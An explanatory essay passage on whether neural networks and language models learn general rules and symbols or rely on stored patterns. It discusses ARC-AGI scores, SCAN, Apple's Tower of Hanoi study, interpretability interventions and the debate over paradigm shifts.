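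In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation without thinking. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next reply. It might pass for a person, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers who wrote the list.

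Block's machine, which converses by looking up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation, shows that good performance doesn't logically guarantee any particular mechanism, but nobody could build it. If a conversation had only a hundred turning points, with ten sensible ways to continue at each, the list would have 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real system that converses well about things nobody has listed must use some more compact method.

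The same reasoning gives testers a way to rule out a memorized list of answers. A large network might store the answer to every three-digit multiplication, but there are about 4 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store. A network that multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly must therefore have learned some way of multiplying. Its answers still wouldn't show which way, or whether it involved anything like rules and variables, so researchers would have to study the network's internal workings to find out.

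Whether a model has stored answers or learned a general method matters even to someone who cares only about what AI can do. A stored answer is useful only when the same question comes up again, while a general method also works on new questions. Forecasters who extend a trend to new tasks assume that models have learned something closer to a method.

Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in 1965 between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is what the speaker actually says and understands. A fluent English speaker who knows the grammar can still get lost in a long sentence because their memory is limited. The distinction explains how a person can fail despite having the knowledge, but critics of AI usually use it to argue that a model can succeed on a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure.

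The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that we should allow for both possibilities in machines as well as people. For example, image-recognition networks sometimes label what looks like television static as an animal. But the network has to choose a label from its list, while a person can just say that the image looks like static. When experimenters showed people such images and asked them to guess the network's label, the people did much better than chance. Similarly, language models receive tokens rather than letters, so miscounting the letters in a word may not show that a model can't count.

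These two problems have different effects on the odds. Take the test from the earlier example, starting again from 60%. Suppose first that half of the models that would have failed pass anyway, because they find a shortcut. Then suppose instead that half of those that would have passed fail for some incidental reason, such as the format of the questions:

| Kind of test | Probability of S after a pass | Probability of S after a failure |
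|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 91% | 33% |
| Shortcuts rescue half of the failures | 70% | 33% |
| Incidental problems spoil half of the passes | 91% | 51% |

If a model could pass a test by using a shortcut, a pass is much less informative, but a failure is as informative as before. Incidental problems that could make a capable model fail have the opposite effect, making a failure much less informative without weakening the evidence from a pass. Someone who dismisses a success because the model might have used a shortcut should therefore say what shortcut could have worked on that test, and someone who dismisses a failure should say what else caused it.

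### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Mitchell points out that researchers tend to name benchmarks after the abilities they hope to measure. By 2021, the best models had scored higher than people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Newspapers reported that computers were now better than people at reading. But the tests covered only very limited versions of these abilities, and many contained statistical patterns that gave away the answers.

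Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 articles from leading conferences. It warns that weak links between test tasks and the abilities they represent can lead to poorly supported scientific claims. The review gives a reason to discount high scores in general, but it can't show how much of any particular model's improvement is genuine.

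Contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions or very similar ones in training, is easier to check for because someone can write new questions. In 2024, the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Many models did worse on the new questions, but the leading ones did almost as well as on the originals. So contamination was a real problem, but it didn't explain the best results.

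However, new questions of the same kind can't show whether a model's ability is limited to that kind. A model might have learned to solve school mathematics problems in general and still be unable to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a benchmark to test for this limitation.

### Puzzles that each have a new rule

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to remove the top and bottom objects. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts.

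Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every ARC puzzle follows a different logic, so knowing the rules of old puzzles shouldn't help with new ones. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children typically have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. He thinks a system that has only stored many skills should do badly on ARC, however useful it is elsewhere.

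In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet accepted that enough stored skill could automate many jobs, perhaps most of them, if the world stayed the same. But he thought no amount of training could cover everything a general intelligence would need, because the world keeps changing. Patel objected that Chollet called the same ability "skill" in a person and "memorisation" in a model. He also suggested that creativity might just be combining enough stored patterns.

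ARC was a useful test because Chollet and Patel disagreed about what would happen next. Chollet doubted that scaled-up language models could solve it, and thought that progress would require combining deep learning with a search through possible programs. Patel asked why the best language model wouldn't master ARC within a year. The scaling side had already made one bad prediction. Some of Patel's friends at leading AI companies had been sure that existing models could solve the puzzles, but when they tried Claude 3 Opus on the public ones, it scored about 25%.

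In December 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more. In early 2025, Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex rules. Scores on that rose quickly too:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the first public competition | 2020 | about 20% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
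| Winner of the 2024 competition | 2024 | 54% | – |
| o3, pre-release version | December 2024 | 76–88% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 2025 | 45% | 8% |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | November 2025 | – | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | – | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | late 2025 | – | 54% |
| Land's combination of three models | early 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some secret, so small differences mean little. Costs also ranged from about 20 cents per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle for the 2025 competition winner to $31 for Poetiq's harness and about $39 for Land's system, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for about 50 cents a puzzle.

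The phrase "easy for humans" overstates how certain the human scores are. Two people who took the secret ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%, but another study estimated that the average person scores 64% on a somewhat easier public set. For ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried it, which doesn't show that a typical person can solve them all.

### What the ARC scores settled

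The scores are strong evidence against the view that neural networks can only repeat what they have stored. Chollet and colleagues agree that the newer models can adapt to unfamiliar tasks to some degree. This supports the deep-learning claim, because a prominent critic had thought networks would need a new ingredient to do so.

The scores give much less support to the claim that scale alone is enough. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, despite a huge increase in scale. The big jump came with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Chollet and colleagues consider that advance comparable to the transformer. They also say that written reasoning can be interpreted as a program in ordinary language, which would make o3's success look more like what Chollet had predicted. That description may be fair, but if every useful chain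 of reasoning counts as a program, it is hard to see what result could show that program search is unnecessary.

Land's system is also no evidence against the claim that symbolic mechanisms are needed, because it is neurosymbolic. It uses three language models to write computer programs, runs the programs, and uses other models to rank the results.

Doing fairly well on ARC also turned out not to require much general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle, has 7 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, far more than GPT-4o, although it can't hold a conversation. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, scored 20% after learning only from the puzzle it was solving. These results count against Chollet's theory that a system without general intelligence would do badly. A high score is better evidence of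 general ability when the model can also do many other things, but such a model may have trained on similar puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues found signs of such practice when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. They concluded that its training data had included a lot of ARC material. The secret puzzles could still have been new to it, but training on many similar puzzles may have given it an advantage that the test was supposed to remove. They couldn't measure how large any such advantage was.

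In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues looked for shortcuts more directly. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 basic concepts such as inside and outside, and asked for both the answer and the rule. They then judged whether each stated rule used the idea the designers intended.

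When the puzzles were given as numbers, o3 got 77% right, compared with 73% for people. But in the version where o3 could also run programs, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that used an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

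The gap between people and o3 is uncertain because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's wording also suggests that they thought more about objects and less about rows and cells. However, people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use the same shortcuts.

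When the models received pictures, by contrast, judging them only by their answers would have underestimated how well they understood the puzzles, as Firestone warned. With programming tools, o3 got only 29% of the answers right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often had trouble with basic things such as the size of the grid. When it received numbers, o3 scored 76% with the tools and 77% without them. So at least on these simple puzzles, it didn't need a separate program interpreter to do as well as people.

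Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a standard that doesn't depend on any one test. He and his colleagues therefore responded to the rising scores by designing an interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. A critic can always try to write another test, but how long each test lasts is informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, while ARC-AGI-2 scores passed 70% in about one year. But the second test used the same format as the first, so developers had a head start.

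## What a symbolic mechanism is, and whether neural networks learn one

High ARC scores show that a model can find and apply an unfamiliar rule, but not how it does so. It might bind objects to variables, or combine thousands of learned associations that happen to produce the right grid. To tell which it does, we need a definition of symbol manipulation that some systems would not meet, and a way to find out what happens inside a network.

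### What counts as manipulating symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the standard definition of a symbolic mechanism, which they called a physical symbol system, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A symbol is a physical pattern that can be part of a larger pattern, called an expression. The system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

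Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has everything general intelligence requires, and that nothing else can be generally intelligent. If they were right, anyone who analysed a generally intelligent machine or animal would find a physical symbol system. They didn't say that anyone has to build the symbols in, so a network that developed a symbol system in training would also fit their hypothesis.

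In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a neural network. They set out two conditions for a symbolic system, which they called "classical". First, a complex representation has parts that are also representations, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, the system's processes respond to this structure. For example, a rule that derives P from anything of the form "P and Q" works whether P is a single letter or a long formula.

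They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The other is a small network in which a unit labelled "A and B" activates a unit labelled "A". Both give the same answer. But the network's labels only help the reader, and no part of the "A and B" unit stands for A. To infer C from "C and D", the network would need another connection, while the tape machine could use the same rule. Spreading each representation over many units wouldn't change this, because a representation can have many parts without any of them standing for anything.

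Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) defends three components of symbol manipulation: relations between variables, structured expressions, and a distinction between individuals and kinds. The last one matters when, for example, a colleague owns one of two identical mugs. A system that represented each mug only as a bundle of properties, such as blue and ceramic, could link the colleague only to those properties, so it would treat both mugs as the colleague's.

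Marcus illustrated the importance of variables with a network trained to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 1010 copied as 1010 and 0100 copied as 0100 expect 1111 to become 1111, but the network tended to give 1110. Training adjusted the connections to each output unit separately, and the correct value for the last unit was always 0, so that unit never learned to output 1. The network had learned to copy some of the digits without learning the general rule, which is to output x for any input x.

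A harder case is a network that can put any word into the template "Good morning, x". It might store a separate response for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, which would look like a rule but involve no variable. Or it might have one mechanism that copies whatever word is in a certain position. This mechanism has a variable (the position), a temporary binding (the word that is there now) and an operation that works the same way for every word. Testing the network with an invented name would help distinguish the two, because the network would have no stored response for it.

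Transformers learn to copy in this way. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that carries information from one token to another. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, largely regardless of what the tokens are.

Copying a word is only a small part of what a symbol system does, as Newell and Simon described it. The greeting network can't take a phrase apart, store its own rule as an expression and modify it, or keep track of whether two greetings were for the same Anna. It applies a rule to a variable but isn't a full symbol system. Most of the evidence about neural networks concerns individual components like this one, and a network can have some without the others.

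### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. For example, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that it would be very odd for someone to understand "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". A symbol system explains this easily, because both thoughts combine the same parts in the same way.

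*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If a neural network can't explain why thought is systematic, it isn't an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains this by implementing a symbol system, it isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory, just as a description of a computer's transistors isn't an alternative to a description of the program they run.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that many connectionists had already tried to give their networks structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had gone furthest in explaining how such representations might work. In his scheme, each word and each role, such as chaser or chased, is a list of numbers. The network binds a word to a role by multiplying every number in one list by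 every number in the other, then adds the results for all the words.

Suppose dogs is (1, 2), cats is (3, 1), chaser is (0.6, 0.8) and chased is (−0.8, 0.6). "Dogs chase cats" is then:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2.4&1.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1.8&2.6\\0.4&2.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each row of the sum by the chaser list and adding the products gives the chaser. The top row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, so the chaser is (1, 2), or dogs. The same calculation with the chased list gives (3, 1), or cats. "Cats chase dogs" has a different sum, but a network that can represent one sentence this way has everything it needs to represent the other.

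No number in the final grid represents dogs alone. Smolensky concluded that the numbers cause the network's behavior and that the symbolic description is only approximately true, as Newton's physics is in a world that obeys quantum mechanics. In this example, each word can be recovered without error because the two role lists are perpendicular. If a network had to fit many roles into a small space, each recovered word would be slightly mixed with others, and the network would make mistakes that a symbol system wouldn't.

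Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the words aren't present in such a grid, so they can't cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had shown that a network could be systematic but hadn't explained why minds have to be. The first objection depends on what "present" means, but the second is harder to dismiss. If a network becomes systematic only with suitable training, its design doesn't explain why people are always systematic.

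The dilemma is about psychology and is much weaker as an argument about engineering. Someone who wants to build AGI needn't care whether a network "merely" implements a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement one, so their argument gives no reason to expect larger networks to fail.

The dispute also changes if a network learns its symbols in training. Yang and colleagues concluded that the symbol-like processing they found in Llama3-70B counts against Marcus's view that networks need innate symbolic machinery, but they thought it could vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that human thought needs symbols of some kind. Learning symbols in this way would therefore be a success for deep learning, even though connectionists would have regarded it as a defeat.

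### Known words in new combinations

Whether training produces this kind of systematic behaviour is something experiments can test. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did so in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs about 21,000 commands with sequences of actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, the usual choice for language before transformers, on some of the commands and tested them on others:

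| Test commands | Best networks' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | over 99% |
| Needing longer action sequences than any in training | about 21% |
| Combining "turn left" with other words, after training on it only alone | about 90% |
| Combining "jump" with other words, after training on it only alone | about 1% |

The networks had seen "walk twice" and "run twice", and had learned what "jump" meant, but they couldn't carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because that action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". The failure with "jump" resembles that of Marcus's copying network, which had never had to produce a 1 in the last place during training.

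In 2023, Lake and Baroni got much better results from a small transformer by changing its training. They trained it on many short tasks. Each task gave it a few instructions in an invented language, along with their meanings, and required it to interpret new combinations. The meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. This approach is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn from the examples in each task.

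They also taught such a language to 25 people, in which "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for repeating something three times. People interpreted new instructions correctly 81% of the time, compared with 82% for the network and 58% for GPT-4. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. On SCAN's "jump" test, a version trained with the same method had an error rate below 1%, but it failed when the answers were longer than those in its training data.

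Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, take such results as evidence that networks can be compositional if they have the right incentives and practice. The network's design didn't have to change, which supports the deep-learning claim. However, the researchers chose tasks that practised exactly the skill they wanted to test, so the result is weaker evidence about whether scaling alone would produce that skill. Ordinary text may provide some similar practice, since a document often defines a term and then uses it in new sentences.

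In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI large language model 14 examples of how to break SCAN commands into simpler ones and build up the answers. The model got 99.7% of the longer commands right, compared with 16% when they used ordinary step-by-step examples. SCAN had been public for four years, so the model may have trained on it, but memorised answers should have helped with both kinds of prompt. The model evidently had the necessary abilities but didn't reliably combine them without help.

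Newer models rarely show the extreme gaps that SCAN revealed. According to Griffiths and colleagues, these models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, which probably requires combining things that didn't occur together in training. But small changes to the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can still lead them to answer it when they should refuse. Image generators can also attach a property to the wrong object. These failures suggest that the models' rules depend on content that a symbolic rule would ignore.

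### Apple's long puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short general procedure solves it for any number of discs. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

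The models did well on small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, they started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. This looks like strong evidence that they couldn't apply a rule regardless of the puzzle's size.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy objected that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that models sometimes said they were stopping to keep an answer short. He also pointed out that another puzzle, about crossing a river in a three-seat boat, has no solution for six or more pairs of passengers, and that the Apple team had still counted these versions as failures by the models. Lawsen later said his reply had started as a joke, and it contained mathematical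 errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

Output limits explain only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. But 10 discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and the models already failed at that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, though it could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. It had probably seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training, which suggests that its success depended partly on familiarity.

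However, a model can know a rule and still fail because of occasional mistakes. If each move independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a model would complete the 10-disc puzzle about 36% of the time, but at 99% it would do so only about once in 30,000 attempts. A sudden fall to zero could therefore come from a small error rate rather than a missing rule. Marcus, who thought the study was damaging to language models, acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs, but he argued that an AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability.

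Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program for 15 discs. That shows they could express the general rule, although an interpreter would have to run the program. Deng and Li (2025), in *How Large Language Models Need Symbolism*, argue for connecting models to symbolic tools on problems with little data. Such a connection may be a good practical solution, but it doesn't show that the network itself can follow the rule.

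Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant tested this more directly later in 2025. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning, solved a 20-disc puzzle of over a million moves without an error. The researchers' software gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The network could apply the rule to one arrangement after another, but it needed outside software to keep track of the puzzle and correct mistakes.

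### Changing a network to see what it uses

A network's right and wrong answers can be explained in several ways, so researchers also study what happens inside it. Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, the structure of an expression must cause the system's behaviour, so finding something that looks like a symbol isn't enough. Changing it should also change the answer in the way the rule predicts.

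Researchers often begin by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives probing as an example of researchers using an association to justify a claim about control. It also warns that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to the results of quite different interventions, which makes papers hard to compare.

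Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used a stronger method called an interchange intervention. They trained a transformer with 38 million parameters to work out the value of a variable in a 17-line program. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant assignments, the network has to follow the chain from z to q to b to find that z is 8.

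To find where the network carries this value, they ran the network on a second program, identical except for the starting number, say b = 3, and recorded the network's activity. They then ran the original program again, but replaced the activity at one place in the network with the activity recorded there for the second program. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, that place carries the value on its way to the answer. Repeating this at different layers and tokens shows the value's route through the network.

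The value moved along the chain of variables from one group of layers to the next. Wu and colleagues also found separate sets of directions in the network's activity for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, compared with 87% for swapping only the name directions. This resembles a computer's memory, where a program can change the value stored under a name without changing the name.

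The network learned this slowly. For the first 800 training steps it guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by using shortcuts, such as answering with the number on the first line, and stayed near that level for thousands of steps. Its accuracy rose above 99.9% only later. Someone studying it at step 14,000 could have concluded that it lacked a way to bind variables, when it needed only more of the same training.

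Even after training, the network kept the first-line shortcut and used its general method when the shortcut would have failed. The programs required at most four steps, so Wu and colleagues didn't show that the network could follow a chain of forty, as an ordinary program interpreter could. Many training programs contained misleading chains of assignments, which made shortcuts less useful. A network trained on easier programs might never have needed a general method.

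Yang and colleagues used similar interventions on Llama3-70B, which was trained on ordinary text and other data rather than on a task designed for the experiment. They compared patterns such as "sun, door, sun" and "door, sun, sun". Both end in "sun", but it repeats the first word in one pattern and the second word in the other. When they transferred the activity of certain attention heads from one pattern to the other, the model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the other rule. Because the last word was the same in both patterns, the shift had to come from its role.

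They also disabled the heads that seemed most important, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the less important heads to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on the first group of heads for this task.

However, the heads that represented roles still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. This finding also fits Smolensky's idea that a network's symbols are only approximate. Evidence from one task may not extend to others. Griffiths and colleagues describe a circuit that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", but it stops working when the wording changes slightly.

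### What makes a network learn the rule

Yang and colleagues studied a finished model, so they couldn't tell what had caused it to develop these heads. Li and Webb investigated this by training small networks with different data and designs. To test for symbolic processing, they changed a network's activity at one word so that the word seemed to have the other role, then counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. They called this the flip rate:

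| What they varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

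Some networks with low flip rates still answered almost every ordinary test question correctly. Li and Webb exposed their weakness by reversing the roles, so that a token that had only been A in training was now B. Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed this test, but those trained on 10,000 tokens passed it. The smaller set had allowed networks to associate tokens with roles without learning the rule.

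Even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to master the task. Marcus directed much of his 2001 criticism at plain networks like this. But the role-reversal test is easier than his copying example, because each token had already been a correct answer in training, whereas his network was never trained to produce a 1 as the last digit.

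These results give scaling some support, because larger collections of text usually contain more varied patterns. They also show that more data may not help if it only repeats the same patterns. However, extra training on narrow data eventually produced a sharp rise in the flip rate, so varied data isn't the only way for a model to learn a rule.

Li and Webb's results also support Fodor and Pylyshyn in one respect. The same design could produce a network that followed the rule or one that relied on associations, so the design didn't guarantee systematic behaviour. The experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and the networks developed only some of the mechanisms found in Llama3-70B. The experiments don't show how much variety a large model would need to learn the rules involved in law or scientific research.

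### What networks imply about human thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematic behaviour as evidence that the mind uses symbols, because they thought other systems couldn't explain it. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks have weakened this evidence. Networks can now combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. By one measure, 67% of the sentences produced by even GPT-2 had a new grammatical structure. If networks can do these things without built-in symbols, then people's ability to do them is weaker evidence that their minds contain symbols.

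Following the neuroscientist David Marr, Griffiths and colleagues distinguish the problem a mind solves from the process it uses to solve it. Aerodynamics explains what a bird's wing has to achieve, while feathers and muscles explain how the bird flies. Similarly, logic might describe good reasoning without describing what happens in someone's head. Griffiths and colleagues think symbols remain useful for describing the problem, but that neural networks increasingly explain the process.

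Human mistakes give this view some support. Both people and language models judge logical arguments less accurately when the logic conflicts with what they know about the world. Lake and Baroni's network also matched the variety of people's answers better than a purely symbolic model did. But a symbolic system can also make mistakes, for example if it has limited memory, so imperfect reasoning doesn't rule out symbols in the mind.

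The best objection is that networks learn from things that symbol users made. Their training data include language, mathematics and computer code, and developers also use symbolic programs to check the networks' answers. So a network's success doesn't show that people think without symbols. The network might reproduce the structure of human thought by learning from its products, even if people's own thinking depends on symbols that the network doesn't have.

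Griffiths and colleagues partly accept this. They say networks have shown these human-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, and point out that children also learn from language and school. That makes a modern child more like a network, but it doesn't explain how people without such material began to create language and mathematics. They may have done so gradually, with each generation learning from a slightly richer set of symbols than the last.

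People and networks also differ in how much language they learn from, as Pinker pointed out. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people need about 10 million to 100 million words, and networks trained on roughly that much don't yet have strong symbolic abilities.

Infants can learn simple rules by seven months of age. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played infants of that age two minutes of patterns such as "ga ti ga", then tested them with new syllables. Of the 16 infants in one experiment, 15 listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Llama3-70B needed only two examples to continue a similar pattern, but it had already trained on an enormous amount of text. The infants also had some experience of speech and whatever evolution had given them, so neither result shows how a learner gets this ability from a child's experience alone.

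The studies of the internal workings of networks also complicate the argument of Griffiths and colleagues. If networks reason well because they have learned to process symbols, without anyone building symbols in, their success may make it more plausible that the mind uses symbols too. Taylor Webb co-wrote both the Llama study and the paper with Griffiths, and the two are compatible. Griffiths and colleagues say that networks might implement traditional symbolic systems, work in a completely different way, or do something in between, which they consider most likely. They propose training networks on more child-like experience and studying the mechanisms that develop. If such networks learned to bind variables as children do, there would be less reason to think that people are born with symbolic machinery, though people might still think with symbols they had learned.

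## What counts as a new technique when a trend continues

Li and Webb's networks learned to process symbols although nobody had built symbols in. Commercial systems also improve because developers keep changing how they train the models and what software surrounds them. People who trust in scaling and people who think a mechanism was missing can both cite these improvements as evidence. Which view an improvement supports depends on what the developers added and whether that counts as a new kind of technique.

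### Seven additions since GPT-3

Since GPT-3, developers have added training on human preferences, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long written reasoning and code execution. Some systems also choose the best of several attempts, or pass formal proofs to a program that checks every step. The software around the model manages memory, for example by replacing a long history with a summary.

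If "scaling" means only what happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3, none of the seven counts as scaling. The scale-alone claim is then hard to test, because the leading developers no longer build models that way. But developers can scale an addition once they have it. Introducing reinforcement learning was a change of method, while using ten times as much computing power for it a year later is scaling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as general pre-training, and even more.

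The claim that scaling the present method will be enough therefore needs a date, because the method changes. In 2026 it includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The claim was much bolder in 2020, when the method included neither.

### Attempts to define a paradigm shift

In May 2022, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a deep learning and language researcher at the University of Edinburgh, asked other researchers for concrete, falsifiable predictions. Marcus offered some about what future systems would contain, but didn't say when. Miceli-Barone wanted something more definite, so Marcus asked him to define his terms, and Miceli-Barone described the existing regime in a short tweet. In his reply to Alexander, Marcus used the tweet as a test: anything outside its first sentence would count as a paradigm shift.

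This was sensible, because people can describe the method they already use more easily than one nobody has invented. Marcus's example of what would qualify was a language model that was only one component of a larger system, alongside something like a memory where the system could write and read symbolic statements. He put the odds of reaching AGI by scaling existing kinds of network alone at less than 20%.

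Others had different standards for what counts as new. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, thought a paradigm shift was almost certainly necessary, partly because GPT-3 had no external memory. A reader then asked Marcus about Memorizing Transformers, a design from earlier that year that gave a transformer an external memory. If that design counted as a paradigm shift, the shift had happened before anyone placed a bet.

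Genewein and colleagues define the "current paradigm" much more broadly, to include pre-training, reinforcement learning, written reasoning, search through several answers, retrieval of stored information and the use of tools. They report a fairly broad consensus that this is not yet enough for AGI. But they call most of the missing ingredients, such as working memory and continual learning, "evolutions" of the paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with leading models. They use "paradigm shift" only for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures.

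A weakness of this definition is that it depends partly on what researchers find interesting. Continual learning could require a very different kind of network and still count as an evolution because many people were looking for it. World models are even harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues list explicit representations of them among possible paradigm shifts, but discuss robust internal ones as part of the current paradigm's evolution.

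Here is how the seven additions come out under four definitions:

| Addition | Anything beyond size | Model is one part of a larger system (Marcus, 2022) | Outside the current paradigm (Genewein and colleagues) | Joins explicit symbols to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Yes | No | No | Only during training |
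| Long written reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search through several answers | Yes | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Code execution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory management | Yes | Arguably | No | Depends on what it stores |

Suppose the first AGI is a language model that reasons at length, runs its own programs and keeps notes. Marcus could say it required a paradigm shift, while Genewein and colleagues could call it an ordinary product of the current paradigm. In 2022, Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift. Whether this model counted as that outcome would depend on whose definition was used.

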